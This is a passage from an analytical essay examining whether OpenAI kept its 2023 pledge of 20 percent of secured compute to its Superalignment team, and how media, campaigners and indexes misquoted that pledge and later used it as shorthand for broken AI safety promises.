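These two accounts are the most telling evidence, but they are also among the least well supported. If both are accurate, OpenAI had abandoned the pledge by the time it disbanded the team, so the pledge was broken even though its term had three years left. If both are wrong, the remaining evidence is a very low share, some refusals and no known plan, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge.

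### Whether OpenAI could still catch up

OpenAI could still supply the compute after disbanding the team, because its computing power has grown so much. By Epoch AI's estimates, it had about 17 times as much at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. In the example, that is about 1,700 units a year instead of 100. Using all of its computing power, OpenAI could deliver the smallest version of the pledge, 20 units, in a little over four days, and the larger version, 80 units, in about 17 days.

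The plan also never depended on a large team. Leike told Filan that the beauty of recruiting AI systems to do alignment research was that "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". If OpenAI's models can now do much of this research, the company could use the promised compute with fewer people than it had in 2023. It could do so near the end of the term, which is roughly when Leike had expected to need the compute most.

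People still have to decide what the models should work on and check the results, and those who had prepared to do this were leaving. Fortune (2024) names eight researchers who had left by late August 2024, including Burns, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. That is a lot to lose in three months, though some of them may not have worked on Superalignment. OpenAI also lost the unit responsible for requesting the compute, and after May 2024 no manager had a specific claim on the 20 percent.

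The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Disbanding the team made catching up less likely and much harder to check, but didn't rule it out. With this correction and the one about the recipient, the argument supports the narrower charge that by May 2024 OpenAI had probably stopped trying to keep the pledge as written. It doesn't show that the company will have fallen short when the term ends in July 2027.

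### How much time is left

OpenAI's best defence against the charge that it failed to deliver the total is that the pledge's term hasn't ended. As of December 2026, seven months remain. This defence doesn't address the charge that the company gave up on the pledge, and it has been getting weaker. The fourth year began in July 2026, so even on a schedule that left most of the promised compute until late in the term, OpenAI should be spending it now.

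Outsiders wouldn't notice if OpenAI delivered the promised compute, because the 17 units due in the fourth year would be about 1 percent of what its chips could deliver in a year at the end of 2025. The company would have to announce it, and it passed up a good opportunity to do so in 2024. The senators' letter, published on the U.S. Senate site, asked about future steps as well as past ones, but Kwon didn't mention a plan for later years.

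### Scarce chips and other teams

OpenAI was already short of chips when it made the pledge, and it knew that giving one team a fifth of them would mean taking them from others. Chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, but the pledge was for a share of what OpenAI had already secured, so it did not depend on new supplies. Setting aside a fixed share is only worth announcing if other people will want the same chips, since otherwise the team could have them anyway.

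A shortage of compute might excuse a slow start, but it is a poor excuse for the later years. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI had separately agreed to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from Nvidia. The company put its 2023 capacity at 0.2 gigawatts. A fifth of that is 0.04 gigawatts, or 0.4 percent of the Nvidia deal alone. Researchers will probably find uses for every new chip, so the company may feel just as short of compute as before, but keeping the promise would take a far smaller share of its compute than it would have in 2023.

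OpenAI chose the defence that other teams used the compute. This could be true, but only the company can supply the evidence, and it never has. The defence is more plausible for 2026 than for 2024. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for the new monitoring that Constantin reported. Going by the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, if the system covers just 6 percent of the company's compute, its 20 percent overhead alone uses about as much compute as a fifth of the 2023 chips could supply.

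Monitoring may not count toward the pledge, because in 2023 OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem", which suggests research. A monitor that catches a model misbehaving protects people at the time, but it helps solve the problem only if researchers learn something from it that will work on much more capable systems. OpenAI's August 2026 post announcing the changes, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, has separate sections on advancing alignment research and on monitoring models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. So the company still describes the two as separate kinds of work.

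### Whether spreading the researchers out was better for safety

AI safety experts who spoke to The Information thought the team might have been too cut off from other researchers, which is one argument for breaking it up. Researchers who work alongside the people training the next model can see problems early and may find it easier to get a fix adopted. They might also get better hardware than the team's old cluster.

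The article also gives reasons for doubt. The new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its eight-member board, and the committee consisted of four of those directors, including Altman.

The researchers' departures that summer are modest evidence that the reorganisation did not give safety researchers more influence and more GPUs, since more of them would probably have stayed if it had. But they had also just lost both of the team's leaders, and people with their skills often get offers from rival companies.

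Even if the reorganisation was a good idea, it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its compute pledge. The company could have moved researchers to other teams and still reserved GPUs for their work. It would have needed to track that compute, for example by giving alignment projects their own budget code and totalling their GPU hours each quarter. Goldman (2024) and the other reporters who covered the reorganisation that week didn't mention any compute moving with the team.

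### Whether OpenAI ever meant it

Kahn wrote that his findings called into question "how serious OpenAI ever was" about the pledge. The evidence that it wasn't serious is mostly Murati's remark and Leike's comment that the initiative helped retain staff. thezvi also quotes Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, on an earlier plan to have countries compete to fund the company. Hedley thought the risk of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the danger of the plan.

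None of this shows that the pledge was insincere. A chief executive who worries about losing staff has a motive to keep such a promise as well as to make it, since researchers who don't get their GPUs may leave. Several people also had to approve the pledge or put their names to it, and they may not have had the same intention. Neither Leike nor Sutskever acted as if he thought the offer was fake. Leike told two interviewers in detail how he would use the compute, and Sutskever made the problem his main research focus.

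Murati's phrase "never realistic" fits carelessness better than deception. It suggests that the company promised a fifth of its compute without working out whether it could spare that much from its product and research plans. Such a promise is reckless, but the people making it may have believed it. Budget documents from the summer of 2023 could settle the matter, because a line for the 20 percent would show that OpenAI meant to deliver it at the time.

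### The researchers who relied on it

Another argument concerns the people who acted on the pledge, rather than its wording. thezvi describes a familiar kind of bad treatment, in which someone offers you something that was their own idea and you rearrange your life because of it. Nothing relevant changes, but they don't deliver, and when you ask why, they say it was never realistic. He writes that this once happened to him with an offer to fund a company, and that it made him lose other opportunities and damaged a friendship.

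OpenAI plainly hoped people would act on the pledge. In the announcement's summary, it followed the 20 percent pledge with a call for "excellent ML researchers and engineers to join us". Further down, it told successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch". Joining meant leaving a field where they had a reputation. Plenty of compute was a good reason to take that risk, and by Aschenbrenner's account it was how OpenAI recruited a lot of people.

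If this is right, the late schedule is a much weaker defence. A researcher who joined in the autumn of 2023 needed GPUs for experiments in 2024. Compute that arrives in 2027, after OpenAI has dissolved the team, is no use to them, even if it makes up the full 20 percent. Hearing that a product safety group had used it would not have comforted them much.

The argument has limits. Leike said publicly that the compute wasn't necessarily for his team, so a careful applicant had some warning. thezvi admits he should have expected to be disappointed, though he doesn't think that excuses the other side. The pledge may also have affected few people, since the team ended with only about five more members than it started with. Any recruits who joined and later left, and anyone who stayed because of the pledge, would add to that number, but no researcher has publicly described turning down a particular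 job because of the 20 percent.

This is a moral argument, whatever a court would decide, and it doesn't require OpenAI to have supplied the compute regardless of circumstances. A company's plans can change, and it can find that it promised too much. At that point, OpenAI owed it to its researchers to tell them promptly, so that they could decide whether to stay. Leike apparently learned of the change from Murati only after he had complained.

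## How the pledge became shorthand for broken safety promises

Kahn wrote in Fortune that his findings about the team's GPUs also called into question whether people should trust "other public commitments the company makes". Journalists, campaigners and academics have since cited the pledge in arguments about whether to trust OpenAI's commitments, usually in a single sentence. Some of those sentences misstate what OpenAI promised.

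### Repetition without corroboration

The business news site Quartz ran the story the same week. It attributed its information about the team's compute to Fortune's unnamed sources or to Leike's posts, using phrases such as "sources told Fortune". It asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply.

Quartz mentioned two of the possible schedules that Kahn's source had described, 20 percent a year and 5 percent a year, but left out the late schedule, which is the most favourable to OpenAI.

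The video game site Shacknews changed more of Kahn's account in *OpenAI reportedly failed to keep promise to control potentially dangerous AI*. It called his sources "sources at the company", although he had described them only as familiar with the team's work, and some may already have left. They had told Kahn that the team never got the compute. Shacknews reported them as saying that OpenAI never allotted it "to controlling dangerous AI", which would rule out other teams using it for the same problem. The headline also changed a promise to supply compute into a promise to control dangerous AI. OpenAI never promised that, and had warned that the research might fail.

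Corroboration has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the original source, though people will probably feel surer of a claim they find on three sites than of one they find on a single site. Suppose a reader of Kahn's article puts the odds at nine to one that the team was badly short of compute. Quartz had no way of telling whether Kahn's sources were right, so it was equally likely to repeat the story either way. If that likelihood was 60 percent, the odds after reading Quartz are still nine to one (9 × 0.6 to 1 × 0.6).

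The senators who cited Kahn's article in a footnote and the X users who linked to it in a proposed Community Note added no new evidence about the GPUs. The New Yorker added some, because Farrow and Marantz did their own interviews, though some of the people they interviewed may also have been Kahn's sources.

### The pledge as an example

The day after Kahn's article, Lawfare published *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* by Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib cited the pledge as one of the steps OpenAI had once taken to show that it was handling a dangerous technology responsibly. Another was putting itself under a nonprofit board, most of whose members had no financial stake in the company. He called the pledge "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose main expense was computing power.

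Salib then asked why people who think AI could be catastrophic would leave arguably the best place in the world to work on the problem. He answered that OpenAI had probably stopped taking the danger seriously. He also considered whether the company had been "just kidding all along", in which case the board and the pledge would have been "bizarre pieces of performance art". He thought this less likely, because companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger.

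Salib treats the pledge as a costly signal, an action that reveals a company's sincerity because an insincere company wouldn't pay for it. He relied on Leike's posts for the compute problem and didn't mention Kahn's article, which weakens this step. If OpenAI never handed over the GPUs, the pledge had cost it little by May 2024 and was poor evidence that the company had ever been serious. The nonprofit board is better evidence, since OpenAI actually set it up and the board fired Altman.

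In October 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication about AI and capitalism, reported that OpenAI had closed its AGI Readiness team. To show that the company was "compressing decades of corporate scandals into a single year", the journalist revisited the events of that May, including Leike's resignation, the exit agreements and, in one sentence, the unfulfilled compute pledge. The journalist credited Fortune for the compute story but didn't mention that its sources were anonymous.

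Campaigners have also made this argument. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published The OpenAI Files, a dossier on the company's leadership and safety record. They wanted to stop OpenAI from loosening its nonprofit's control and removing the cap on investors' profits. Their press release, The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), lists "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments" among the findings. It doesn't specify which commitments or mention the 20 percent figure. It cites the failures as a reason not to rely on OpenAI's word once its legal duties are weaker.

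The groups had gathered more than 200 sources for the whole dossier, but any one claim in it may rest on a single article. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, pointed out that news outlets had already published much of the material. Collecting the reports makes a pattern easier to see but doesn't make any of them more reliable.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades the leading AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) includes the pledge in the evidence on whether OpenAI complies with its public commitments. The entry gives no percentage. According to the entry, OpenAI pledged "a specific amount" of its computational resources to the Superalignment effort, also announced this at the UK's AI Safety Summit, and disbanded the team after its leaders left. The institute linked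 to OpenAI, Leike, The Verge and Wired, but not to Kahn's article, although it cited Fortune's count of departing safety researchers elsewhere in the index.

The institute left out the percentage and so avoided misstating it. It also gave no verdict, leaving its reviewers to decide whether the facts amounted to a broken promise. The reviewers gave OpenAI a D+ for governance and accountability. They expressed concern about the disbanded safety teams and the move towards a for-profit structure, so the grade can't be attributed to the pledge.

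The institute also credited OpenAI with Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for research on aligning superhuman AI. That promise is much easier to check than the compute pledge because people outside the company can confirm whether they received any of the money.

The New Yorker's estimate of the team's share let commentators compare it with the promised 20 percent. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised the article and put the pledge under the label "Safety on paper only". It wrote that OpenAI had promised the team "a fifth of its computing power" and that the team got around 1 to 2 percent "on the oldest hardware". The researcher who spoke to the New Yorker had said that most of the team's compute, not all of it, was on the oldest cluster. Tech Brew then quoted an OpenAI representative's reply to a request to interview researchers working on existential safety: "That's not,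 like, a thing." Here the pledge illustrates OpenAI's decline from a company that publicised its concern about extinction to one whose spokesperson seemed not to recognise the subject.

Some commentators have questioned Altman's trustworthiness without citing the pledge, though it would have given them one more example. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus used the same New Yorker investigation to argue that Altman shouldn't decide alone whether to release a dangerous model, but he didn't mention the compute. He referred to his earlier call for outside review in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. Nolan similarly drew on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* for former executives' complaints about Altman's character.

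### How the wording changed

People were already misquoting the pledge in 2023, when most of them were praising it. In July of that year, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI had a new team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". It called the team the largest commitment to AI safety research by any leading lab or government. It added that 20 percent might not be enough, since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that labs put about half their resources into safety. Comparing the two figures makes sense only if both are shares of a lab's total resources.

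The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters story, *ChatGPT maker’s mission to prevent AI from ‘going rogue’*, under a headline about "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power". Shapira's opinion piece for The Information, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, also left out the date and named the team as the recipient, with "20% of its compute resources to its superalignment team". Other outlets were just as brief but accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* has "20% of today's secured computing power".

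Kahn's own article has the accurate wording in the text and the loose wording in the headline, which far more people would have seen.

When Altman restated the pledge in August 2024, reporters introduced new errors. Windows Central changed his "at least 20 percent" to "up to 20%". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* kept the "at least", but said he had "reaffirmed" a pledge for "safety measures", when the original pledge was to the Superalignment team. It also said Leike had claimed the company "had not kept this commitment". Leike's resignation posts hadn't mentioned the pledge, and that claim came from Kahn's unnamed sources.

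The Future of Life Institute made a similar mistake when it wrote in its 2024 index that Leike had raised concerns about OpenAI's leadership denying him compute. Reporters had also heard about those refusals from unnamed people. A writer who remembers both stories could easily attribute the anonymous claim to Leike, who had his own complaint about compute. But this makes the evidence look stronger than it was, because readers can weigh a named team leader's accusation in ways they can't weigh an anonymous one.

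| Wording | Where it appeared | What changed | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of today's secured computing power" | The Decoder, 2023 | Drops the four-year term, keeps the base | Nobody much |
| "20% of OpenAI's compute" | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Drops the base and the term | OpenAI at first, its critics later |
| "20% of its compute resources to its superalignment team" | Shapira, 2023 | Drops the base, makes the team the recipient | OpenAI at first, its critics later |
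| "20% of its computing power" | Kahn's headline, 2024 | Drops the base and the term | Critics |
| "At least 20%" for "safety measures" | The Decoder, 2024 | Drops the base and the term, widens the purpose | Mostly OpenAI |
| Leike said OpenAI hadn't kept the commitment | The Decoder, 2024 | Gives an anonymous claim a named source | Critics |
| "Up to 20%" | Windows Central, 2024 | Turns a minimum into a maximum | OpenAI |

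Leaving out what the 20 percent was a share of changes the pledge the most. In the earlier example of a company tripling its compute every year, that omission made the promise at least ten times as large. Writing "a fifth" for "20 percent" or "computing power" for "compute" doesn't change the meaning. In 2023 the omission made OpenAI look generous, and the company had no reason to complain. After Kahn's article, it made the shortfall look bigger.

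The shorthand also leaves out the pledge's deadline of July 2027. For now, the omission favours critics, because readers can't tell that OpenAI still has time to keep the pledge. After the deadline, it will favour OpenAI, because readers won't be able to tell whether the pledge is overdue.

Careless reporters aren't solely responsible for the loose version of the pledge, because OpenAI used it too. In May 2026 ConductAtlas recorded a passage from an OpenAI safety page saying that the company had set up the Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem. The passage, probably left over from 2023, doesn't specify what total the 20 percent was based on or what period it covered. Someone reading it that month would have understood the pledge the same way as a reader of Fortune's headline.

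### Why this case became the example

The Superalignment pledge included a number, a start date and a named team, and anyone could link to the public announcement. Writers could compare what OpenAI had announced with what people said the team received, and readers could see the difference without understanding alignment research. Most complaints about a company's safety culture rest on conflicting personal impressions. OpenAI has closed several other safety teams, but none of those closures became shorthand for broken promises.

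Because the team had a name, reporters also knew whom to ask. If OpenAI had promised the 20 percent to alignment in general, without a new team, the people best placed to notice a shortfall would have been scattered around the company, and each would have seen only part of it.

The timing also helped. The team's leaders had just resigned, Vox had just exposed the exit agreements, and Johansson had just accused the company of imitating her voice. Shacknews mentioned the Johansson dispute at the beginning and end of its short article. Editors were looking for stories about whether OpenAI could be believed, and Kahn's story included a specific percentage.

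The closure of the AGI Readiness team in October 2024 is a good comparison because it also came with a well-known departure. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left after six years at OpenAI and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. That is arguably a graver statement than a complaint about GPUs, but OpenAI hadn't promised his team a specific amount of any resource. Brundage said that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, but also that OpenAI had offered to support his future work. The Obsolete Newsletter had to look for signs of frustration in "a close read" of his post, and conceded that he might have few real complaints.

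Brundage told colleagues that some of his team's projects would move to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. A critic can call the closure a bad sign, but nobody could measure what share of that promised work had been done.

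In August 2026 OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted bioweapons. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded the closure in its AI incident monitor as *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Software classified it as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because it might lead to harm but no one had yet reported any. Preparedness had at least one duty that could be counted. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2024 index, OpenAI's safety framework at the time required the team to send the board monthly updates. But only the directors could have known whether the updates arrived, and a missed update is less newsworthy than a failure to deliver a fifth of a company's compute.

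OpenAI might well have avoided the scandal by promising "substantial compute" instead of 20 percent. Kahn's sources could still have said that the team was short of compute, but the company could have replied that what the team got was substantial. Other companies may have concluded that vague promises are safer. If so, using the pledge as shorthand for broken safety promises has the unfortunate side effect of discouraging promises that outsiders have some hope of checking.

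### Objections to the shorthand

The claim that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute and delivered 1 or 2 percent compares shares of two different totals. Taken directly, those figures suggest that the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was due. Adjusted for the growth in OpenAI's compute, the team's average was an estimated 2 to 4 percent of the 2023 base. That is between a tenth and a fifth of what it was due, even if the pledge meant 20 percent of that base every year. This is still very little, but the direct comparison roughly doubles the gap. It also assumes that other teams contributed nothing and that the compute was due in equal amounts from the start.

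The phrase "never delivered" in Fortune's headline also suggests that the time for delivering is over. It was too late to deliver the compute to the team, which no longer existed, but the pledge runs until July 2027. OpenAI still has time to fulfill it, though it may seem unlikely that the company is quietly catching up.

The inaccuracies make critics easier to rebut. When critics say OpenAI promised the compute to the team, the company can truthfully reply that it didn't, as Kwon did in his answer to the senators, and the conversation moves on before anyone asks how much compute went to aligning superintelligence at all. The most damaging parts of the story are the refused requests, the lack of any known schedule and Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic, and none of these depends on exaggerating the 20 percent.

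The pledge is weaker evidence that voluntary promises don't work. One broken promise shows that AI companies don't always keep their word, but not how often they do. This promise was also unusual because OpenAI made it to nobody in particular, attached no reporting to it and could check it only against its own private accounts.

EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* cites an August 2025 study of 16 companies in which average compliance with voluntary promises was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, well above average, even though it is the company best known for a broken safety promise. The low average still suggests that voluntary promises are unreliable, so someone arguing for regulation would do better to cite it than the pledge.

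The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute concluded that what companies say they will do is "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The index no longer has a separate indicator for compliance with public commitments, where the Superalignment pledge had appeared in 2024. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the companies' voluntary system is eroding before governments have built anything to replace it.

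Axios also warned that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, which are matters of judgement, but it matters less for the finding about pause pledges because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

Using the compute pledge as shorthand for broken safety promises obscures how it differs from the pause pledges. The four companies changed the published terms of their pause pledges. OpenAI left its 2023 announcement unchanged but, according to former employees, didn't supply the compute. A law that prevented companies from changing the terms of their promises would address the first problem, but to detect the second, a regulator would also need to see how companies use their chips.

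People can't explain what a pledge was a share of, how long it ran and what it was for every time they mention it, and most who use the shorthand are right that OpenAI's researchers got far less than the announcement had led them to expect. But an accurate version can still be brief. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, on the problem of aligning superintelligence. People who knew the work of the team leading that research say it never got close to that share before OpenAI disbanded it ten months later. OpenAI says it is keeping the promise but has not published the figures that would show whether it is.
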